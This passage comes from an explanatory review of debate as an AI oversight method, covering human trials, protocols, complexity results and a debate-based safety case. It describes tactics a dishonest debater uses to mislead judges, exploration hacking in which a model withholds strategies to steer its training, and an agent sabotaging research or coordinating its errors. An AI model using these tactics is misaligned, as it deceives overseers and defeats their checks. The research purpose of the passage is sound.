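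The team now wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. It stopped measuring small differences and began looking for dishonest strategies that won, changing the rules to block them, and testing again. The trials are therefore good evidence that certain tactics work on people, but they don't show how often debate succeeds.

### How the dishonest side won

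In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the point. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked another question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A dishonest debater could also speak first, break the problem down misleadingly, and then make only true statements within that framework.

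The team replaced free-form debate with rounds. Both debaters supported their positions at the same time with two to four short claims, then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Judges knew that exactly one debater was honest, so they could look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases.

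Narrowing the dispute to short claims created a new problem, because short claims are often ambiguous. In one debate about an iceberg containing air and floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer pushes any water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to a judge who barely knew what displacement was.

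The team's answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. If copies keep giving the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time.

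The team illustrated this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and that two of them are "between 5 and 10". The vague wording would let the debater count 5 in both halves of the range. Under cross-examination, the debater has to say whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, only 7 is left and the claim is false.

Cross-examination relies on copies of a debater. Developers can copy a model, but the trials used people and had to approximate copying. If an answer surprised the opponent, the players went back to the original claim and replayed the debate from there, which required some good faith. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends the problems that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially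 long. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game with cross-examination might have no equilibrium, because a debater's copies need to agree with each other but remain unpredictable to the opponent, who is also a copy.

The team continued to find tactics and add rules in 2020. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list them:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the weak point | Rounds that each pursue one contested claim |
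| Making true claims that together mislead | Debaters may contest whether the claims in a round favour the answer |
| Changing what a phrase means | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same dispute forever | Choosing the next subject costs part of a debater's score |
| Overstating a probability | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |
| Exploiting claims that depend on each other | Each probability takes the opponent's earlier claims as given |

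The rule on overstatement is needed because a debater who claims 99.99% certainty when 98% is right will look like the better forecaster 98 times out of 100. The last rule covers cases where an honest debater knows that two claims cannot both be true but not which one is false. The debater should give the first claim a 50% chance and the second a 0% chance if the first is true, because simply giving each 50% would suggest that both might be true.

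The team also screened its judges, who had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This was meant to select careful readers who still needed the debate.

### One false step in a thousand

None of these rules helped with a problem Beth Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was sure the water would squirt equally far from both if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

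Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has too many steps to check, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

Such arguments can arise easily, as an example from formal logic shows. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims both A and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is true, her second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, her first claim is false and her second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one of her two claims is false, but nobody knows which.

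Alice can defend each of these claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After two rounds she has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and after ten rounds she has 1,024.

Suppose Alice's argument has a thousand steps and Bob, the honest critic, has to name the false one. He can only guess, so in 999 debates out of 1,000 the judge checks a correct step and Alice wins. Narrowing the dispute by halves doesn't help, because Bob would have to pick the half containing the error about ten times in a row, which is roughly as unlikely as guessing the step directly.

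If the judge instead rejected any long argument that a critic doubts, a dishonest critic could defeat a true argument of a thousand steps by insisting that it contains a mistake. The judge can hardly tell this case from one where an honest critic doubts a flawed argument, because in both the critic cannot find the mistake and any step that is checked is likely to be correct. If only one of the thousand steps were false, the judge would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion would fail only when at least 100 steps were false, about 30 random checks would give the same chance of finding a false one.

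Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a huge number that mathematicians know to be composite, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They worried more about the physics arguments. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no obvious difference between these arguments and honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

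The evidence for this last point is limited. A reader asked in the comments whether the researchers had asked other experts to find the flaws in the arguments, and the reply was that they had not done so systematically. Another suggestion was for Bob to argue that Alice's argument has a suspicious form. He may well be right, but his suspicion might come from having solved many similar problems, and he may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

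The 2018 theorem, which says that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, does not rule out obfuscated arguments, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would check all thousand steps of Alice's argument and name the false one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate can be trusted only for problems in a much smaller class called MA. For these problems, a debater can write out a complete proof, and a judge who may use random numbers can check it.

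Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The trials showed that people could often create this situation on purpose in ordinary language.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the case where a complete argument exists and the debaters can write it out. They call their protocol "doubly-efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge, though the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

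Suppose a person with enough time could solve a problem by following instructions for T steps. Some steps are plain calculation, while others require human judgment, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. The honest debater should need only slightly more than T steps of work (on the order of T log T), and the number of human judgments the judge requests should not grow with T.

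If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out every step, predicting what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Bob can now find the one false step in a thousand by going through them all and predicting how a person would judge each. The judge checks only the step Bob names. Alice can no longer rely on statements that nobody can settle, because a person must be able to judge each step.

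People often disagree, however, which brings back a problem from the 2018 paper. When a step is random, Alice can report whichever outcomes favour her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the debaters generate the randomness together.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice goes through the studies and leaves out any with a clear flaw. At each decision, the protocol works as follows:

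1. Alice states how likely a person would be to call the study flawed, say 75%.
2. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the study counts as flawed. Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so Alice leaves it out.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many human raters. Alice loses if the share who call the study flawed is too far from 75%, and otherwise Bob loses.
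5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result that Alice reaches at the end stands.

The sum in step 2 is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is random, so Alice cannot choose the outcome. She can only misstate the probability, and Bob can challenge that.

If Alice shifts each of T probabilities by 1/T, each error may be too small to detect, but together the errors could still reverse the result. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the procedure may be to human judgment by requiring it to be K-Lipschitz. If every human probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kε, where K is a fixed number.

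Under this condition, the judge reaches the right answer with probability at least 3/5 as long as the debater arguing for it plays honestly, whatever the opponent does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can make an error as unlikely as desired. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. This improves on checking every step only if K is well below the square root of T.

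The number of human judgments does not grow, but it may still be large. With the constants printed in the paper and K = 1, one challenge would require about 20 million, although people writing proofs of this kind rarely try to keep the constants small. The researchers also wrote a version of the main proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The protocol can only establish what people would conclude after checking everything. It requires debaters that can predict human judgment very accurately and a complete argument that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the paper, explains why such an argument may be too long. A model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem quickly, while the version that people can check might be as long as all the model's training text.

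If Alice's argument has a thousand steps, and each relies on a shortcut that takes another thousand steps to justify to a person, the complete argument has a million steps. Alice would have to write only two thousand if Bob chose one of the original thousand and she justified only that one. But Bob would then have to choose among steps that no person can judge directly. Alice could fill those steps with claims that neither debater can settle, and her obfuscated argument would work again.

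The follow-up suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can really solve the kind of problem her argument relies on by constructing similar problems whose solutions he knows. If her argument depends on factoring large numbers, for example, he could multiply two primes and ask her to recover them. The follow-up reports that this works in some cases and fails in others.

### Prover-estimator debate

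*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets Alice expand only part of her argument but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice must then show that one of his estimates is wrong.

Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then has four steps:

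1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. A trusted random draw based on Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rules determine whether the original claim follows. The result is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
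4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw. Alice's reward in each round is

reward = w × s × (result − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and s is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The weight w increases from round to round. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Alice can also earn a small reward at the start, which she is more likely to receive the more probable Bob considers her answer.

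These rewards stop Bob from doubting everything. Suppose Alice defends a true claim, Bob gives it a 20% probability, and she calls that too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim is 90% likely, he has contradicted himself, and she gains 0.7 times the weight on average. To stay consistent, he must give at least one true subclaim a low probability. Alice chooses that subclaim next, and eventually a person judges one of these claims. If Bob has given it 20% and the person finds it true, Alice gains 0.8 times the final weight. The weights increase so that this gain exceeds anything she lost earlier.

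### What happens to the thousand-step argument

Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice presents all thousand steps of her false argument as subclaims in a single round. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He does not know which step is wrong, but he can state that one is and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true.

Alice now has to choose a step and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says too low, she is right 999 times out of 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time. The one time she is wrong, she has chosen the false step and loses 0.999. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says too high. She receives no starting reward either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being true, so the argument that won almost every debate under the earlier rules now earns her nothing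 on average.

Bob's strategy depends on saying how the steps are related. If he treated them as independent, his probabilities would imply about a 37% chance that all thousand are true. This would contradict his 0% for the conclusion, and Alice could exploit the contradiction.

A thousand subclaims have too many combinations to handle in one round, so in practice Alice must split her argument over several. The theorem's bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. If Alice halves the argument each round, Bob gives each half a 50% chance of being correct. Within the half she chooses, he gives each quarter a 75% chance, and so on, until he gives a single step about 99.9%.

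The difficulty comes when Alice is honest and all thousand steps are true. Suppose a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on each step. Alice can choose any step, call his probability too low and have a person confirm it, but she gains only 0.001. Honesty still earns more than lying, but the difference is so small that detecting it would take around a thousand training debates, and checking steps at random would work about as well.

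The paper therefore requires arguments that depend less on each subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means the conclusion is less sensitive to errors in the subclaims. For a chain of q steps that must all be true, ρ equals q, because an error in any one step is enough to change the conclusion.

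In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to give the supporting studies at least a 25% chance of being wrong on average. Alice can then choose the study he doubts most and gain at least 0.25 when a person confirms it.

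The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, where d is the number of times the argument is split. This holds against any Bob, however powerful. In the other direction, for every Alice there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who keeps her average reward to at most

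P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. This part of the theorem does not require stability, so Bob can defeat false arguments of any form. Developers could also use Alice's average reward to tell whether training had worked, because she can only reach the honest level if her answers are nearly always correct.

### How much of the problem remains

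One can object that prover-estimator debate avoids accepting false arguments that nobody can refute, as earlier protocols did, only by rejecting true arguments that depend on too many delicate steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this limit but argues that it is the safer failure, because a developer loses a correct answer instead of trusting a wrong one. Alice also needs only one stable way to make her case. For example, a programmer who cannot prove that every line of a large program is correct could provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program would not depend on any one of them.

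Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that depend on every step. The paper suggests that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It calls the idea that all important problems fall into these two groups "an optimistic hope". Long chains of informal reasoning, like those in the physics trials, might belong to neither.

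The theorem proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. The proof constructs Bob by starting with uninformed probabilities and repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could exploit. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has for the problems debate is meant for, and the paper says that this procedure "cannot be run". Bob also has to be matched to a particular Alice, so the guarantee covers a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then adapts to it. If Alice learned new tricks faster than Bob could adapt, she could benefit from false arguments in the meantime.

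The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in any one debate. It has already been corrected, because the definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. That definition used the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

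Prover-estimator debate also loses part of what made the 2018 proposal attractive, because Bob no longer explains to the judge why Alice is wrong. The judge gets only a set of probabilities and a final claim to check. The paper leaves open whether a protocol could restore the exchange of reasons without letting obfuscated arguments back in. It gives recommendations for experiments with language models but does not test the protocol on them.

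## What must be true for the proofs to apply to people and trained models?

The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters and a judge who follows the rules without error. Before relying on them, a developer would need to know whether a person could do the judge's job and whether the judge's verdicts would favour true answers. Training would also have to produce debaters that play as the proofs assume, and a system that usually answers correctly would have to be safe enough to use.

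### How much of a debate must the judge read?

The 2018 theorem requires a judge who runs in polynomial time, which could still mean reading millions of words. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort more precisely. Debate Query Complexity (DQC) is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a question correctly, whichever debater is lying. The bits can come from the question's input or the debate transcript, and the judge can use each one to decide which to read next. The length of the transcript does not count.

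Suppose a circuit can answer the question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks them.

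If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of the gate values she wrote must be wrong, because correct values would have produced the correct answer. Naming one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more, so DQC is at most log₂(s) + 3, and doubling the size of the circuit raises this bound by one bit. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes about a million bits and the judge reads 23.

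Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, although, unlike in OpenAI's trials, nobody questions a copy of the opponent. The judge could instead follow a single path through the circuit, as in the 2018 proposal, but would then read about one bit per layer. If the million gates formed a thousand layers, the judge would read about 1,000 bits instead of 23.

The same method can shorten the judge's own work. In any debate that settles a PSPACE problem, the judge's check is a computation of polynomial size, so Alice can write it out too and Bob can point to an error in it. If checking an n-bit question takes n³ gates, the judge reads 3 log₂(n) + 3 bits. In general, the judge reads O(log n) bits, which is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems debate can decide when the judge reads O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class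 is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not on its content.

A judge must read at least log₂(n) bits to answer a question that depends on all n bits of its input, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions. The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is, but 20 is the lower bound. The proven upper bound depends on the size of the checking circuit, and with n³ gates it would be about 63 bits, which is still very few.

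Counting bits treats all bits as equally hard to judge. Reading the output of an AND gate takes no thought, while checking a study for serious flaws may take an expert a day. The model also assumes everyone knows the circuit, which leaves out human judgment. The paper lists questions of human value as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Like the 2018 theorem, the result assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the faulty gate.

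### What if Bob cannot find the error?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a way to win without knowing where the error is. He picks part of Alice's argument at random, and the rules limit how easily a few errors could overturn her conclusion.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately.
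3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice splits that subclaim in turn.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 papers do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single error could have reversed the result, and Bob's chance of finding it might have been only 2%.

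To extend this to other kinds of argument, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Using weights that reach this minimum, he picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form one of these sets, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Li and colleagues show that limiting ρ is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

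The chance of catching a false claim over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions, each ending in one human judgment, would catch a false claim 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them to the same depth would take 970,299 judgments.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also applies to each individual question. Prover-estimator debate offers neither advantage. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training, but they have not trained any models to test this.

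Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ judgments to check an argument with sensitivity ρ at every level. Doubly-efficient debate needs fewer judgments only because Bob predicts the rest. Long chains of steps that must all be true therefore remain as hard to check as they were in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment to get around this limit, but they suggest that a better protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

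### Can the truth lose before a careful judge?

In these protocols, the judge decides by checking one small claim. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey instead study a judge who weighs all the evidence presented. Their model, feature debate, is based on the 2018 pixel game. The world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters see every feature's value, while the judge knows only how likely each value is.

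Each debater first gives an answer, which may be a probability. They then take turns revealing features, N each. In the model, they never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature, but doesn't consider that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

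Suppose the question is whether every component of a machine works. Each component has a 50% chance of working, and in fact they all do. If the machine has five components and each debater gets five turns, the honest debater can reveal every component, and nothing the opponent reveals will change the judge's mind. More generally, if each debater gets N turns, the honest debater wins in this model whenever the answer depends on at most N features.

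Now suppose the machine has ten components. The honest debater reveals five working ones, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. The judge calculates that the other five have a 1 in 32 chance of all working. Debaters who foresee this will both answer "about 3%", although the machine works. The judge's calculation is correct, but the debate was too short for the honest debater to reveal all ten components.

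A dishonest debater can also use up the opponent's turns by revealing a fact that seems to refute the honest answer until the honest debater reveals another that explains it. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for problems by reversing the order of speakers. If the judge's final estimate would be 30% with one order and 70% with the other, debaters playing optimally may give an answer that is wrong by at least 20 percentage points. But the test can miss serious failures. In the example of the machine with ten components, the judge's final estimate is about 3% with either order.

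The honest debater loses there partly because it can reveal features but cannot make general claims. Under the 2018 rules, it could say that all ten components work and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate but leave them out of this model. These claims would help only if the judge could trust the opponent to find any broken component.

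### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Most of the theory assumes debaters know how the judge will decide, but in training they have to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models training as a series of rounds. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer, a Responder attacks it, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters know a set of rules the judge might be following, but not which one it actually follows, and nobody tells them the true answers. The aim is for the Proposer to give as few wrong answers as possible.

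Earlier formal work counts each debater's losses, but losing as few rounds as possible against the strongest opponent is a useless goal for the Responder. The strongest Proposer always gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument, so every Responder loses every round against it, and one that never looks for an error does as well as any other.

Lechner and colleagues show how this can ruin training, using a single question that the debaters face repeatedly. The Proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments, one sound and one empty. If the Proposer uses the sound argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever the Responder says, but if it uses the empty one, the judge announces whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it while it wins, and tries a new one after a loss.

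If the Responder always names the Proposer's own answer, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument wins every round and never changes. The chance of that start is 1 in 4, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. Yet both debaters are playing optimally for minimising worst-case losses, and the Proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average.

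The paper's remedy is to minimise regret, which ignores losses that a debater could not have avoided. Let T be the number of rounds and U the number in which the Proposer gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument. The Responder's regret is its losses minus U, and the Proposer's regret is simply its losses, because a Proposer that knew the judge's rule would never lose. Then

wrong answers ≤ T − U = Proposer's losses + Responder's losses − U = total regret

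The first step holds because the Proposer is right in all U rounds, and the second holds because exactly one debater loses each round. So if both debaters have low regret, the Proposer must give few wrong answers. In the example, a Responder with no regret always names the opposite answer. This defeats every combination of answer and argument except the right answer with the sound argument, so the Proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however long training lasts.

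Developers could not measure this regret from the verdicts alone, because the verdicts don't show whether the Responder could have won a round it lost. Low regret may also be impossible. In another example, some sequences of questions force the Proposer to lose half the rounds on average. The Proposer can then guess at random on an easy question, even after the judge has revealed the answer, without worsening its worst case. Debaters that minimise worst-case regret can therefore get half the answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

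Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more study. But a competing Proposer that remembered the judge's answer would also do well on the easy question, so the example mainly shows a weakness of judging strategies by their worst case. The cooperating debaters in the model also share the goal of finding the truth, but Irving and colleagues made debaters compete because two models with a shared reward might agree on a lie.

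The judge's errors can also do more damage in debate than in ordinary training. In one example, the judge's rule gives the true answer for three of the four possible pairs of arguments, so debaters who argue at random can learn the truth from the majority of verdicts. If the judge instead always announces the false answer in a random third of rounds, the verdict is right in only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of rounds, and the debaters learn nothing from it. A model trained directly on answers could still learn from the majority if a third of them were wrong.

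On some problems, a learner gives at most d wrong answers when the judge is perfect, but on the order of k × d when the judge errs in k rounds. In standard learning with the same limit of d under perfect feedback, k feedback errors add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. The proofs use artificial examples and worst cases, and language models already know a lot about how people judge arguments. In the theoretical model, this knowledge would reduce the number of rules the judge might be following, which could make learning much easier.

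### From honest answers to a safe system

Even a debater that almost always answers correctly could do harm through its few errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results.

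The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks, and then send back a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre after each run. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and it would need a similar safety case of its own. Both copies learn through debate before and after deployment. The sketch counts an agent as honest if its answers are correct.

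| What the developer must show | Main evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium | A proof that models of realistic size can reach it, and evidence that they are not avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | Nobody has a reliable way to rule out such avoidance |
| Near equilibrium, only a small share of answers are wrong | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive discussion, and tests of human judges | Human errors, and questions where a small mistake changes the answer |
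| The share of wrong answers stays low during use | Frequent retraining on debates about the system's answers and actions | Retraining comes too late if one error can cause serious harm |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the agent can affect | The agent might coordinate the errors that debate misses |

Buhl and colleagues do not think this sketch can yet support a strong argument for safety. They identify the guarantee about unused strategies as a major gap. A model might avoid a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater could hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Training would then appear to have finished even though better play was possible.

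One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues expect that reliable tests will also need new ways to examine a model's internal workings. They believe exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and give no evidence for it. They also worry that training might take unrealistically long if the debaters must turn learned shortcuts into full arguments.

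The second claim depends on human judges. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with a hypothetical discussion of the whole tree of arguments, in which people, or models that imitate them, judge every branch. Trial debates in mathematics could measure the judges' accuracy, but the results might not hold for questions whose answers can't be checked.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. But Lechner and colleagues' example shows that errors at random times can still erase the signal if they always favour the false answer. A false argument might also survive the exhaustive discussion by using the same word in different senses in different branches. Cross-examination could expose this, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include it.

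The sketch also contains no evidence that answers would stay the same if the debaters' probabilities were slightly off. When a question is too sensitive to such errors, the likely result is again a missing answer rather than a false one. Li and colleagues' lower bound suggests that a new protocol will not easily remove this limit. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument. For example, an experienced researcher may rightly judge that a project is promising without being able to prove it.

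The last two claims require a setting where a few errors do little damage. Frequent retraining can correct an agent that has started to give worse answers, but it cannot undo a single disastrous action. An agent that planned its errors could also spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking actions. The sketch relies on the datacentre's isolation and regular resets to limit such plans, and assumes that the agent is only slightly better than people at research.

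*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases in general take their name from safety-critical industries but depart from established practice there. Those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers, the paper argues, more often use one to justify deploying a finished system. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because its argument covers training and continued correction.

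## What is consultancy, and is it a fair comparison?

A judge who answers well after a debate may have learned from the opponent's objections, or simply from hearing someone who had read the story. Comparing that judge with one who hears nobody doesn't show which of these helped. Michael and colleagues therefore had judges hear from an expert with no opponent.

In their version of consultancy, the judge and the consultant take turns until the judge decides to stop. The consultant may write 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 characters of quotation. This is twice what each debater gets, so a judge can read the same amount per round under either protocol. The researchers randomly assign the consultant to defend the right or wrong answer.

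Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time ensures that judges encounter the kind of dishonesty RLHF might produce. It also means judges can't infer the right answer from the side the consultant takes, just as they can't in debate, where each answer has a defender. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time.

Researchers still use this design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an AI consultant has three rounds of up to 100 words each to persuade a judge of whichever statement the researchers assign it.

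### Four forms of consultancy

Later experiments changed who picks the answer and what the judge hears. Each form tests something different.

| Form | Who picks the answer | What the judge hears | What an advantage for debate would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | The researchers, at random | One side, with replies to the judge's questions | Debate protects a judge from an adviser who is wrong half the time |
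| Open consultancy | The consultant | One side, with replies to the judge's questions | Debate improves on advice from a model that chooses its own answer |
| Double consultancy | The researchers, who give each answer a consultant | Both sides, without replies to each other | Rebuttals help, beyond the benefit of hearing both sides |
| Opening-only consultancy | Either | One speech and no replies | Debate improves on a single persuasive answer, like those that people rate in RLHF |

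Comparing the opening-only form with a longer exchange also shows whether the judge's questions help. Khan and colleagues called these forms static and interactive consultancy, and found little difference between them.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael introduced double consultancy in 2024 for their experiments on trained debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a variant of it on programming problems, in which two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution and the judge ruled on each one separately. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the second consultant made no detectable difference to a larger judge's score and significantly lowered a smaller judge's. The test was preliminary, and it did not guarantee that the judge heard both sides, because the two consultants could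 defend the same answer.

### What a trusting judge scores

A judge who always believes the consultant shows no skill, but can still score higher under open consultancy than under assigned consultancy. Suppose the judge answers 100 questions. Under assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer 50 times, so the judge scores 50%. Under open consultancy, if the consultant picks the right answer 80 times, the judge scores 80%.

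More generally, let a be the chance that the judge believes a consultant who is right, b the chance that the judge believes one who is wrong, and p the share of questions on which an open consultant is right. Then

assigned accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b)

open accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The table applies these formulas to four invented judges, with p = 80%.

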